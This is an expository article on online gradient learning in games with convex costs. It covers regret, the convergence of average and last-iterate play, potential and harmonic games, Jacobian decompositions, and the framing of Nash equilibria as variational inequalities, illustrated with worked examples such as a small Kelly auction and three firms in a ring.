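# Online gradient learning in games without a potential function

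## Games in which every player follows their own gradient

Online gradient learning in games is the study of repeated play in which several decision-makers each adjust a continuous action, such as a price or a bid, in the direction that most reduces their own cost. It combines ideas from two older fields. The concept of equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own action, comes from game theory. The update rules and a way of scoring them come from online learning, the study of decisions made one after another without knowledge of what comes next. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, survey this combination as a model of the software that sets prices and places bids in many markets. They report that such play can settle at an equilibrium, but can also cycle or become chaotic.

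When gradient steps are used to minimise a single function, progress is easy to check because the function's value should fall. Players in a game usually lack that check. Each player has a different cost, a step that lowers one player's cost can raise another's, and many games have no single function that all the players are descending.

### The game and its equilibria

In a game with $N$ players, player $i$ chooses an action $x_i$ from a set $X_i$ of real vectors that is convex (it contains the segment between any two of its points) and compact (closed and bounded). The action profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ lists everyone's actions, and $x_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except $i$. Player $i$'s cost $f_i(x_i, x_{-i})$ is smooth and, for every fixed $x_{-i}$, convex in $x_i$. It can depend on the other players' actions in almost any way. Economists often write the same model with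 payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed, so their "concave games" are games with convex costs.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile $x^*$ from which no player can save anything by moving alone:

$$f_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \le f_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } x_i \in X_i.$$

Every game of this kind has at least one Nash equilibrium, by a theorem of Gérard Debreu that *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) cites.

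One of their examples is the Kelly auction, in which bidders divide a resource in proportion to their bids. A small version has one unit of the resource and two bidders, each with a bid between 0 and 3. Bidder $i$ receives the share $x_i/(1 + x_1 + x_2)$, where the 1 is an entry barrier that keeps tiny bids from winning everything, values the whole unit at 4.5, and pays the bid. The cost is therefore

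$$f_i(x) = x_i - \frac{4.5\,x_i}{1 + x_1 + x_2}.$$

This cost is convex in $x_i$ because each extra unit of bid adds less to the bidder's share than the one before. If both bidders bid 1, each gets a third of the resource, and the derivative of each cost in the bidder's own bid is $1 - 4.5 \cdot 2/9 = 0$. Since the costs are convex, a zero derivative means that neither bidder can lower their cost by changing only their own bid, so $(1,1)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

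Stacking every player's gradient of their own cost, taken with respect to their own action, gives the gradient field:

$$F(x) = \big(\nabla_{x_1} f_1(x), \dots, \nabla_{x_N} f_N(x)\big).$$

Some authors call it the pseudo-gradient, since $F$ looks like the gradient of a function and need not be one. In the auction, with $S = 1 + x_1 + x_2$, it is

$$F(x) = \left(1 - \frac{4.5\,(1 + x_2)}{S^2},\; 1 - \frac{4.5\,(1 + x_1)}{S^2}\right),$$

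and no single function of the two bids has these expressions as its partial derivatives.

### What happens in a round

The players meet in rounds $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and each round runs as follows.

1. All players choose their actions $x_{i,t}$ at the same time.
2. Player $i$ pays $f_i(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the profile that results.
3. Player $i$ observes the vector $g_{i,t} = \nabla_{x_i} f_i(x_t)$, the slope of their own cost at the action they chose.
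4. Player $i$ uses $g_{i,t}$ to compute the next action.

A player needs only to know their own action set and receive their own gradient. They need not know the other players' costs or how many others there are, and Hsieh and colleagues assume "no knowledge about the rules of the game". The player need not even know that there is a game. In round $t$ they face a convex cost function $f_i(\cdot, x_{-i,t})$ of their own action. This function changes between rounds, and the player's calculation is the same whether other players or something else caused the change. *Online Learning in Games*, a set of lectures by Mertikopoulos (2021), gives the example of auction bidders who arrive day by day without knowing who else is bidding.

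In the small auction, a bidder who knows the sharing rule can compute its gradient from its own bid $x_i$ and the share $s_i$ it won, because the derivative equals $1 - 4.5\,s_i(1 - s_i)/x_i$. In other games, the gradient may be harder to obtain. Mertikopoulos ranks what a player might observe after each round, from best to worst: the whole cost function, the exact gradient at the chosen action, a noisy gradient, or only the cost incurred. Exact gradients are the standard starting point, but Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that they are an abstraction for a seller in an online marketplace, who sees only the profit at the price charged.

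### Online gradient descent and mirror descent

The simplest way to use the gradient is online gradient descent, which Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced for a single decision-maker facing a changing convex cost. The player steps against the latest gradient and, if the step leaves the feasible set, moves to the nearest feasible point:

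$$x_{i,t+1} = \Pi_{X_i}\big(x_{i,t} - \eta_t\, g_{i,t}\big).$$

Here $\eta_t > 0$ is the step size and $\Pi_{X_i}$ is the projection, which maps a point to the closest point in $X_i$. When all players use the same step sizes, their updates combine into one, $x_{t+1} = \Pi_X(x_t - \eta_t F(x_t))$, where $X$ is the set of all feasible profiles. This update has the form of projected gradient descent, with $F$ in place of the gradient of an objective.

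In the auction, suppose the bids start at 0.5 and 2 and the step size is 0.5. The gradient field there is about $(-0.10,\, 0.45)$, so the low bid rises to 0.55 and the high bid drops to 1.78. The next round takes them to 0.62 and 1.59, and later rounds bring both closer to 1, though the same process may not converge in other games.

Mirror descent keeps the idea and changes the ruler. The player first fixes a strongly convex function $h$ on the action set, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive constant. The Bregman divergence of $h$ is

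$$D_h(p, x) = h(p) - h(x) - \nabla h(x)\cdot(p - x),$$

the height of $h$ at $p$ above the tangent plane drawn at $x$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p = x$, though in general $D_h(p,x)$ and $D_h(x,p)$ differ. The update is

$$x_{i,t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in X_i} \big\{\eta_t\, g_{i,t}\cdot x + D_h(x, x_{i,t})\big\}.$$

The first term rewards movement against the gradient, and the second penalizes distance from the current action. *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent* (2019) describes this trade-off in the same terms.

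Two choices of $h$ cover most applications. The first is $h(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$. Expanding the definition gives $D_h(p,x) = \tfrac12\|p - x\|^2$, and completing the square turns the quantity to be minimised into $\tfrac12\|x - (x_{i,t} - \eta_t g_{i,t})\|^2$ plus a constant. The minimiser is the feasible point nearest to $x_{i,t} - \eta_t g_{i,t}$, so mirror descent with this $h$ is online gradient descent.

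The other choice suits a player who randomises over $d$ options. The action is then a vector of probabilities, a point of the simplex, and $h$ is the negative entropy $\sum_k x_k \ln x_k$. On the simplex the Bregman divergence becomes $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/x_k)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To minimise under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and set the derivative in each coordinate to zero:

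$$\eta_t\, g_{i,t,k} + \ln\frac{x_k}{x_{i,t,k}} + 1 + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{i,t+1,k} = \frac{x_{i,t,k}\, e^{-\eta_t g_{i,t,k}}}{\sum_{\ell} x_{i,t,\ell}\, e^{-\eta_t g_{i,t,\ell}}}.$$

In the exponential weights rule, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, the player shrinks each option's probability by a factor that depends on that option's loss, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

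Exponential weights and projection behave differently near the edge of the set. Suppose a player starts at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with step size $\ln 2$, and the first option always has loss 1 while the second always has loss 0. Exponential weights moves to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and then $(\tfrac15, \tfrac45)$, and the first option keeps a positive weight at every step. Projection moves to about $(0.15, 0.85)$ and reaches $(0, 1)$ in the second step.

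*Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) bases its analysis on a "lazy" variant called dual averaging. The player keeps a running total of all past gradient steps and converts the total into an action each round. With entropy and a uniform start, this is again exponential weights. With squared distance, it differs from online gradient descent once the action reaches the boundary of the set, because the running total can drift far outside the set and must come back before the action moves.

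### Regret, and three claims about play

The usual score for such a rule is regret, the player's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$R_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T f_i(x_{i,t}, x_{-i,t}) - \min_{u \in X_i} \sum_{t=1}^T f_i(u, x_{-i,t}).$$

A rule has low regret, or "no regret", when $R_i(T)/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows. The comparison holds the other players' actions fixed, although they might have responded to a different choice. Zinkevich proved that online gradient descent keeps regret at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) restates this result for an unknown sequence of convex cost functions, so the bound holds however the other players act.

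Proofs generally work with a larger quantity. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for every alternative $u$,

$$f_i(x_{i,t}, x_{-i,t}) - f_i(u, x_{-i,t}) \le g_{i,t}\cdot(x_{i,t} - u).$$

Summing the right-hand side over rounds and taking the largest value over $u$ gives the linearised regret. It is never smaller than regret, so any upper bound on it also bounds regret. The players' linearised regrets sum to the largest value of $\sum_t F(x_t)\cdot(x_t - u)$ over feasible profiles $u$, where $F$ is the gradient field. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, use this sum and call it "regret". This usage is common and can mislead readers who compare bounds across papers.

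Low regret concerns one player's cumulative loss. It is easily confused with two kinds of convergence that involve all the players. In the first, average play, $\bar x_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_t$, approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the second, the last iterate, which is the profile $x_T$ that the players choose in round $T$, approaches one.

Convergence of the last iterate is the strongest of the three. If $x_t$ tends to an equilibrium, then so does its average. The most that each player could reduce their loss by switching actions in round $t$ also shrinks to zero. Regret is at most the sum of these reductions, so every player has low regret. None of these implications holds in reverse, as two small games on the interval $[-1,1]$ show.

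In the first game, where both players have loss $-x_1x_2$, neither player may have any regret even though their average play is not an equilibrium. Suppose they choose $(1,1)$ in three rounds out of every four and $(-1,-1)$ in the fourth. Each player's loss is $-1$ in every round, the lowest possible, so neither has any regret. But their average play is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where either player could lower their loss by moving to 1.

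In the zero-sum game where player 1's loss is $x_1x_2$ and player 2's is $-x_1x_2$, the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If the players alternate between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, their average play equals the equilibrium after every even round. But player 1 loses 1 in every round and would have lost nothing by staying at 0, so player 1's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, the fastest possible rate.

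Nobody following a gradient would play that way, so consider what online gradient descent does in the zero-sum game. One step sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 - \eta x_2,\; x_2 + \eta x_1)$, which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \eta^2$. Every step therefore leads outwards until the players hit the boundary, and with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ they go on circling. Their regrets nonetheless stay of order $\sqrt{T}$, and writing out the definitions gives

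$$R_1(T) + R_2(T) = T\,\big(|\bar x_{1,T}| + |\bar x_{2,T}|\big),$$

because the costs actually paid cancel. Average play must close in on $(0,0)$ while actual play never does. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player faces several opponents in pairwise contests and all payoffs sum to zero.

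The distinction matters little if the aim is to compute an equilibrium, because one can run the process and report the average. It matters a good deal to people or firms who play the rounds, because their losses depend on the actions they take, not on the average of those actions. Mertikopoulos and Zhou make this point against the optimisation literature's reliance on averages, and Kim and Alacaoglu give it as their reason for wanting guarantees on the last iterate that hold at every round, with no stopping date fixed in advance.

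### Early work and the open question

Economists studied gradient adjustment before machine learning researchers did. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz published *Stability of the Gradient Process in n-Person Games* (1960) after earlier work on two-sided problems, in which one party descends a function that the other climbs. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that an equilibrium exists even when one player's choices restrict another's. Under a stricter condition that constrains all the players' gradients jointly, he showed that the equilibrium is unique and that a system of differential equations for the players' adjustments leads to it from any starting point. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin introduced mirror descent in 1983 as a method for ordinary convex optimisation. Computer scientists took up gradient play around 2000.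 *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* showed that when two players have two actions each, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. Zinkevich extended this work with an analysis that does not model the other players. His guarantee concerns regret and holds for any number of actions and any opponent, but it does not ensure convergence to an equilibrium.

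Rosen and Zinkevich thus proved two kinds of result for nearly the same update rule, and the gap between them is still the subject's main concern. Low regret requires only that a player's cost be convex in their own action, while convergence of actual play requires a condition on the gradient field as a whole. According to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026), most convergence results for gradient-based methods assume strong monotonicity, a condition under which $F$ pulls any two profiles together at a guaranteed rate. Under plain monotonicity, a weaker condition that the circling game above satisfies, the convergence guarantees are mostly for modified algorithms.

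If the players were all descending one convex function, a proof of convergence would rest mostly on that function's steady decrease. Without such a function, which of these three claims still hold: low regret, convergence of average play, or convergence of the last iterate?

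## When the players' gradients come from one function, and when they do not

Some games do have a single function that all the players descend, and differentiating the costs is enough to tell which. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied such functions in *Potential Games* (1996). A function $\Phi$ of the whole action profile is an exact potential if, whenever one player changes action and the others stay put, $\Phi$ changes by as much as the mover's cost does:

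$$f_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - f_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

The definition does not restrict how a player's move affects the other players' costs. For smooth costs, it is equivalent to $\nabla_{x_i} f_i = \nabla_{x_i}\Phi$ for every player $i$, or $F = \nabla\Phi$.

A weighted potential satisfies the same equation with the left-hand side multiplied by a fixed positive number $w_i$. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive constant does not change which actions minimize it, so a weighted potential can be used to locate equilibria just as an exact one can.

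### The symmetry test

Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the gradient field $F$, the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $\partial F_a/\partial x_b$. If $F$ is continuously differentiable on a convex set $X$, an exact potential exists if and only if $J(x)$ is symmetric at every $x$.

One direction takes a line. If $F = \nabla\Phi$, then $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi$, and the order of differentiation does not matter. For the other direction, fix a profile $z$ and add up $F$ along the straight segment from $z$ to $x$, which lies inside $X$ because $X$ is convex:

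$$\Phi(x) = \int_0^1 F\big(z + s(x - z)\big)\cdot(x - z)\, ds.$$

Differentiating in coordinate $a$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_a} = \int_0^1 \Big[F_a + s\sum_b \frac{\partial F_b}{\partial x_a}(x_b - z_b)\Big] ds,$$

with $F$ and its derivatives evaluated at $z + s(x-z)$. Symmetry allows us to replace $\partial F_b/\partial x_a$ by $\partial F_a/\partial x_b$. The bracket is then the derivative of $s\,F_a(z + s(x-z))$ with respect to $s$, so the integral equals $F_a(x)$. Hence $\nabla\Phi = F$.

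The blocks of $J$ on the diagonal are second derivatives of single costs and are always symmetric, so the test concerns only cross-effects between players. When actions are single numbers, one more unit of $j$'s action must shift $i$'s marginal cost by the same amount as one more unit of $i$'s action shifts $j$'s. In the small auction with $S = 1 + x_1 + x_2$, the two cross-effects are

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_2} = \frac{4.5\,(1 + x_2 - x_1)}{S^3}, \qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x_1} = \frac{4.5\,(1 + x_1 - x_2)}{S^3}.$$

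At bids of 0.5 and 2 they are about 0.26 and −0.05, so the auction has no exact potential.

For a weighted potential the requirement becomes $w_i\,\partial F_i/\partial x_j = w_j\,\partial F_j/\partial x_i$ at every profile. The auction fails this too, because its cross-effects have opposite signs and the weights must be positive. The costs $f_1 = x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ and $f_2 = x_2^2 + 3x_1x_2$ satisfy it. Their cross-effects are 1 and 3, so the weights 3 and 1 make the two sides equal, and $\Phi = 3x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ is a weighted potential. With three players, matching signs are not enough. Multiplying the three pairwise equations together cancels the weights and leaves $J_{12}J_{23}J_{31} = J_{21}J_{32}J_{13}$, where $J_{ij}$ is the cross-effect of $j$ on $i$. A game can easily violate this condition.

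### Why play with a potential cannot cycle

With an exact potential, online gradient descent by all players at a common step size $\eta$ is projected gradient descent on $\Phi$. Suppose $\nabla\Phi$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Since the projection picks the nearest feasible point, $F(x_t)\cdot(x_{t+1} - x_t) \le -\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|^2/\eta$. The bound on the change in $\nabla\Phi$ then gives

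$$\Phi(x_{t+1}) \le \Phi(x_t) - \Big(\frac1\eta - \frac L2\Big)\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|^2.$$

If $\eta < 2/L$, the potential $\Phi$ falls every time play moves, so play never returns to a profile it has left. Because the feasible set is compact, $\Phi$ is bounded below, so the steps shrink to zero. Every limit point of play is therefore a fixed point of the update, and with convex costs every fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. The same result holds for a weighted potential with smaller steps, because each player then descends $\Phi$ with step size $\eta/w_i$.

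The potential need not be convex, even when each player's cost is convex in their own action. For example, if both players have cost $-x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]$, then $\Phi = -x_1x_2$, and $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium but only a saddle point of $\Phi$. A convex potential has no such equilibria, and Briceño-Arias and Combettes note in *Monotone operator methods for Nash equilibria in non-potential games* that finding an equilibrium then reduces to ordinary convex minimisation.

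### Three firms in a ring

A game with three firms shows how little it takes to lose the potential. Firm $i$ chooses a quantity $x_i$ between 0 and some capacity of at least 2, has no production cost, and sells at the price

$$p_i = 2 - x_i - c\,x_{i+1} + c\,x_{i-1}, \qquad c > 0.$$

The indices wrap round, so the firm after firm 3 is firm 1. Each firm's output lowers the price of the firm before it in the ring and raises the price of the firm after it. The cost is minus the revenue, $f_i = -p_i x_i$, which is convex in $x_i$, and

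$$F_i(x) = 2x_i + c\,(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}) - 2.$$

At $(1,1,1)$ the middle terms cancel and $F = 0$, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium for every $c$. Each firm sells one unit at a price of 1. The Jacobian is the same everywhere:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & c & -c \\ -c & 2 & c \\ c & -c & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 2I + c\,K, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

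The matrix $K$ is antisymmetric ($K^\top = -K$). Its eigenvalues are 0 and $\pm i\sqrt3$, so those of $J$ are 2 and $2 \pm i\sqrt3\,c$. A real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so $J$ is not symmetric and the game has no exact potential. It has no weighted potential either, because the cross-effects in each pair are $c$ and $-c$, and no positive weights satisfy $w_1 c = -w_2 c$. By contrast, when all firms sell the same good at a price linear in total output, the cross-effects are equal and a potential exists.

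A cycle of output changes shows why the game has no potential. Firm 3 stays at 1 throughout, and the others start at 1. Firm 1 raises its output to 2, firm 2 does the same, firm 1 returns to 1, and firm 2 returns to 1. The moving firm's own cost changes by $1$, $1 - c$, $-1 - c$ and $-1$ in turn, for a total of $-2c$. A potential would have to change by the same amounts and so fall by $2c$ over the cycle, but it would also have to return to its starting value because all the outputs do.

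### What the two parts of the Jacobian do to motion

Any square matrix $J$ is the sum of a symmetric part $J_s = \tfrac12(J + J^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $J_a = \tfrac12(J - J^\top)$. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) used this split to analyze gradient play in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, motivated by neural networks trained against one another.

The effect on motion is clearest in continuous time, where the players follow $\dot x = -F(x)$. Near an equilibrium $x^*$ in the interior, with displacement $v = x - x^*$, the motion is approximately $\dot v = -Jv$. Since $v\cdot J_a v = 0$ for every $v$,

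$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|v\|^2 = -v\cdot J_s v.$$

Only the symmetric part can change the distance to the equilibrium at a given instant, because the antisymmetric part pushes at right angles to the displacement. In the three-firm game, the distance shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ for every $c$, while the displacement rotates about the direction $(1,1,1)$ at $\sqrt3\,c$ radians per unit of time. With steps of finite size, the rotation also moves play away from the equilibrium, so the steps need to be small when $c$ is large.

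Letcher and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if the symmetric part of the Jacobian $J$ is zero everywhere. Continuous gradient play in such a game conserves $\tfrac12\|F\|^2$, because its rate of change is $-F\cdot JF = 0$. For example, the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ is Hamiltonian and has $\|F\|^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so continuous play circles the origin forever.

*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian one, because the antisymmetric part of a Jacobian is generally not the Jacobian of any function. In a Hamiltonian game, the second derivative $\partial^2 F_a/\partial x_b\partial x_c$ stays the same when $b$ and $c$ are swapped and changes sign when $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Alternating the two swaps, three times each, restores the original order with the sign reversed, so every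 second derivative is zero and $J$ is constant. A game therefore splits in this way only if the antisymmetric part of its Jacobian is the same at every profile. The three-firm game does split, with $\sum_i (x_i^2 - 2x_i)$ as the potential and $cKx$ as the rest. The auction does not, because the difference between its cross-effects varies with the bids.

### Potential and harmonic parts of a finite game

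Games with finitely many actions can always be decomposed. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) represents such a game as a graph. Each node is a profile of pure (non-random) actions, and an edge joins two profiles that differ in one player's action. In terms of costs, the number on each edge is the amount that player saves by switching actions. If the game has an exact potential, these savings are the drops in one function, so they sum to zero round every closed loop. Otherwise some loop has a non-zero total, as the three firms' tour did.

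Every finite game is the sum of three parts:

- In the nonstrategic part, a player's cost depends only on what the others do, so every edge carries zero.
- In the potential part, the savings are the drops in a single function, chosen to fit the savings of the original game as closely as possible in the least-squares sense.
- In the harmonic part, the savings available from all unilateral moves away from any profile sum to zero.

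The parts are unique if we require each player's cost in the potential and harmonic parts to average to zero over that player's own actions. On a general graph there would be one more part, made of circulations around triangles. A game does not have this part because the three corners of any triangle differ only in one player's action, so that player's savings sum to zero around the loop.

Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, one of their examples, has all three parts. Suppose paper beats rock for 6, and the other two wins are worth 3 each. The harmonic part is the ordinary game with a stake of 4. The potential part subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for choosing rock and adds 1 for choosing paper, whatever the opponent does. A player who chooses rock against paper loses 6, of which 4 comes from the harmonic part and 1 from the potential part. The remaining 1 is nonstrategic because it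 depends only on the opponent's choice.

Games with an exact potential are rare. A game between two players with ten actions each has 200 cost entries, and the potential games form a subspace of dimension 119, by Candogan and colleagues' dimension count. A game drawn at random will almost surely lie outside that subspace.

Later work uses a broader definition of the harmonic class, with weights. In the cost form that Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, adopt, a finite game is harmonic if there are positive weights $\mu_i(b)$, one for each action $b$ of each player $i$, such that

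$$\sum_i \sum_{b} \mu_i(b)\,\big[f_i(a) - f_i(b, a_{-i})\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every pure profile } a.$$

Candogan and colleagues' version has all weights equal. Matching pennies satisfies it. In this game, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so at every profile one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. If one player's stakes double, the gains and losses no longer cancel under equal weights, but they do if the weights on the other player's deviations are doubled.

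The definition almost rules out pure equilibria. At a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, so every bracket is zero or negative. Their weighted sum is zero, so they must all be zero, which means every player is indifferent between all their actions. Dividing each player's weights by their total always gives a mixed equilibrium, which is uniform randomisation when the weights are equal.

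### How the two splits are related

A finite game becomes a game with continuous actions once players choose probabilities, so both splits can be applied to it. They sometimes agree, as in another of Candogan and colleagues' examples. Each of three players picks $a$ or $b$, and pays 1 if the choice matches the next player's and −1 if it does not. At $aaa$ and $bbb$, each player can save 2 by switching alone. At each of the other six profiles, exactly one player can save 2 by switching, and these switches form a loop through all six. The potential part therefore comes from a function that is 2 higher at the unanimous profiles than elsewhere, and the harmonic part is a circulation of 2 round the loop.

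Now let $z_i$ be the probability that player $i$ picks $a$ minus the probability that they pick $b$. Player $i$'s expected cost is $z_iz_{i+1}$, so $F_i = z_{i+1}$. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is the Hessian of $\tfrac12(z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_3z_1)$, which is also 2 higher at the unanimous profiles than at the other six. The antisymmetric part contributes the remaining $\tfrac12(z_{i+1} - z_{i-1})$ to $F_i$, which equals the cross-effects in the three-firm game with $c = \tfrac12$.

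The agreement fails when three players' choices interact at once. Let the costs be $z_1z_2z_3$, $z_1z_2z_3$ and $-2z_1z_2z_3$. At any pure profile, the savings from the three possible switches are in the proportion $1:1:-2$, so the game is harmonic with equal weights. But players 1 and 2 have the same cost function, so their cross-effects are both $z_3$ and the Jacobian is not antisymmetric.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) showed in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* that a game is harmonic exactly when there is a fully mixed equilibrium $x^*$ such that, after weighting the players, $F(x)$ is orthogonal to $x - x^*$ for every profile $x$. In the last example, $x^*$ is $z = 0$, and $F(z)\cdot z = (1 + 1 - 2)\,z_1z_2z_3 = 0$. An everywhere antisymmetric Jacobian is far more restrictive, because it implies that $F(x) - F(y)$ is orthogonal to $x - y$ for every pair of profiles.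 Lazarsfeld and colleagues use the weaker property to prove fast convergence for optimistic methods in harmonic games that satisfy a mild regularity condition.

For games whose actions are continuous from the start, *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers a substitute. It projects the gradient field onto the fields that have a potential, using a distance that compares derivatives as well as values. In an alternative version, the non-potential part has zero divergence, so continuous-time play driven by that part alone preserves volume and, if it stays bounded, returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point. The payoffs must be square-integrable over the whole space, a strong assumption that even the quadratic costs of the three-firm game violate. Zero divergence is also rare among games with convex costs, because the divergence adds up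 the curvature of each player's cost in that player's own action and is zero only if every cost is linear in that action.

### No potential, conflicting interests, no equilibrium

A game without a potential can still have an equilibrium, and its players' interests need not conflict. Suppose two players choose numbers in $[1,2]$ with costs $f_1 = -x_1x_2$ and $f_2 = -x_1^2x_2$. An increase in either action helps both players, so $(2,2)$ is the best profile for both, and gradient play moves both actions up toward it. The game has no potential, though, because its cross-effects are $-1$ and $-2x_1$, and no fixed weights make them equal for all $x_1$.

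Conversely, a zero-sum game can have a potential. With $f_1 = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $f_2 = x_2^2 - x_1^2$, the players' costs sum to zero, but neither player can influence the other's best action, and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is an exact potential. Legacci and colleagues argue from this overlap that harmonic games, not zero-sum games, are the true complement of potential games. Knowing that a game is zero-sum is even less informative when there are many players because, as Letcher and colleagues observe, any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose cost is minus the sum of everyone else's.

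A game without a potential can still have an equilibrium. *Learning Nash Equilibria with Bandit Feedback* (Kamgarpour, 2021) works out matching pennies in terms of each player's probability of choosing heads. The Jacobian has cross-effects of 4 and −4, so there is no potential, but $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium. Debreu's existence theorem does not depend on a potential. If the action sets are not compact, a game with a potential may have no equilibrium. For example, if the costs are $f_1 = e^{-x_1}$ and $f_2 = e^{-x_2}$ on the whole real line, their sum is a convex potential, but each player can always lower their cost by choosing a larger number, so there is no equilibrium.

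### Games that nearly have a potential

The assumption can be relaxed to allow an approximate potential. Candogan and colleagues find the closest potential game to a given finite game and use its equilibria as approximate equilibria of the original. If each player's cost differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two games at every profile, then the cost reduction from any unilateral deviation differs by at most $2\varepsilon$. At an exact equilibrium of the potential game, therefore, no player can reduce their cost in the original game by more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the decomposition behind this method to define a score for finite games, which is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

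If two games have similar costs, players can reduce their costs by similar amounts by changing their actions, but gradient play can still behave differently in the two games. For example, the game with costs $\varepsilon x_1x_2$ and $-\varepsilon x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the game in which every cost is zero, which has a potential. No player can reduce their cost by more than $2\varepsilon$, but gradient play still circles, more slowly when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

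Briceño-Arias and Combettes relax the assumption differently. They write each cost as a convex function common to all players plus an individual term, and they require the stacked gradients of the individual terms to satisfy an inequality. The individual terms need not come from one function, even approximately. The three-firm game satisfies the inequality for every $c$, however far the game is from having a potential.

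## Nash equilibrium as a variational inequality

When a game has no potential, its players' separate first-order conditions still combine into a single problem about the gradient field $F$. The problem is to find a feasible profile $x^*$ such that

$$F(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x \in X.$$

This is a variational inequality, a type of problem that mathematicians first studied in the 1960s to answer questions in mechanics, such as how an elastic body settles on a rigid surface. Geometrically, no feasible direction from $x^*$ makes an acute angle with $-F(x^*)$, the direction of the players' gradient steps.

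If $x^*$ is in the interior of $X$, every direction is feasible and the condition reduces to $F(x^*) = 0$. On the boundary, $F(x^*)$ can be non-zero. For example, suppose each of the three firms in the ring had a capacity of ½. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ the gradient field is $(-1,-1,-1)$, so each firm would lower its cost by producing more, but all are at capacity. In any other feasible profile, at least one firm produces less and none produces more, so the product above is positive and the condition holds.

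### Why the solutions are the equilibria

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019) state the equivalence in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* for players who minimise costs, and Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove it for players who maximise payoffs. The proof for costs is as follows.

Let $x^*$ be a Nash equilibrium, and pick a player $i$ and an alternative action $x_i$. Since $X_i$ is convex, the player could move only a fraction $s$ of the way towards $x_i$, and at an equilibrium this saves nothing:

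$$\frac{f_i\big(x_i^* + s(x_i - x_i^*),\, x_{-i}^*\big) - f_i(x^*)}{s} \ge 0.$$

As $s$ shrinks to zero, the left-hand side tends to a directional derivative, so

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_i(x^*)\cdot(x_i - x_i^*) \ge 0.$$

Adding these conditions over all players gives the variational inequality.

For the converse, let $x^*$ solve the variational inequality, and choose an $x$ that differs from $x^*$ only in player $i$'s action. All the other players' terms vanish, which recovers player $i$'s condition. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

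$$f_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \ge f_i(x^*) + \nabla_{x_i} f_i(x^*)\cdot(x_i - x_i^*) \ge f_i(x^*),$$

and player $i$ cannot gain by moving to $x_i$.

Only this last line uses the convexity of the costs. Mertikopoulos and Zhou observe that a weaker property, pseudo-convexity, is enough. A function is pseudo-convex if, whenever its slope at one point in the direction of another is non-negative, its value at the second point is at least its value at the first. The function $1 - e^{-x^2}$ is pseudo-convex but not convex.

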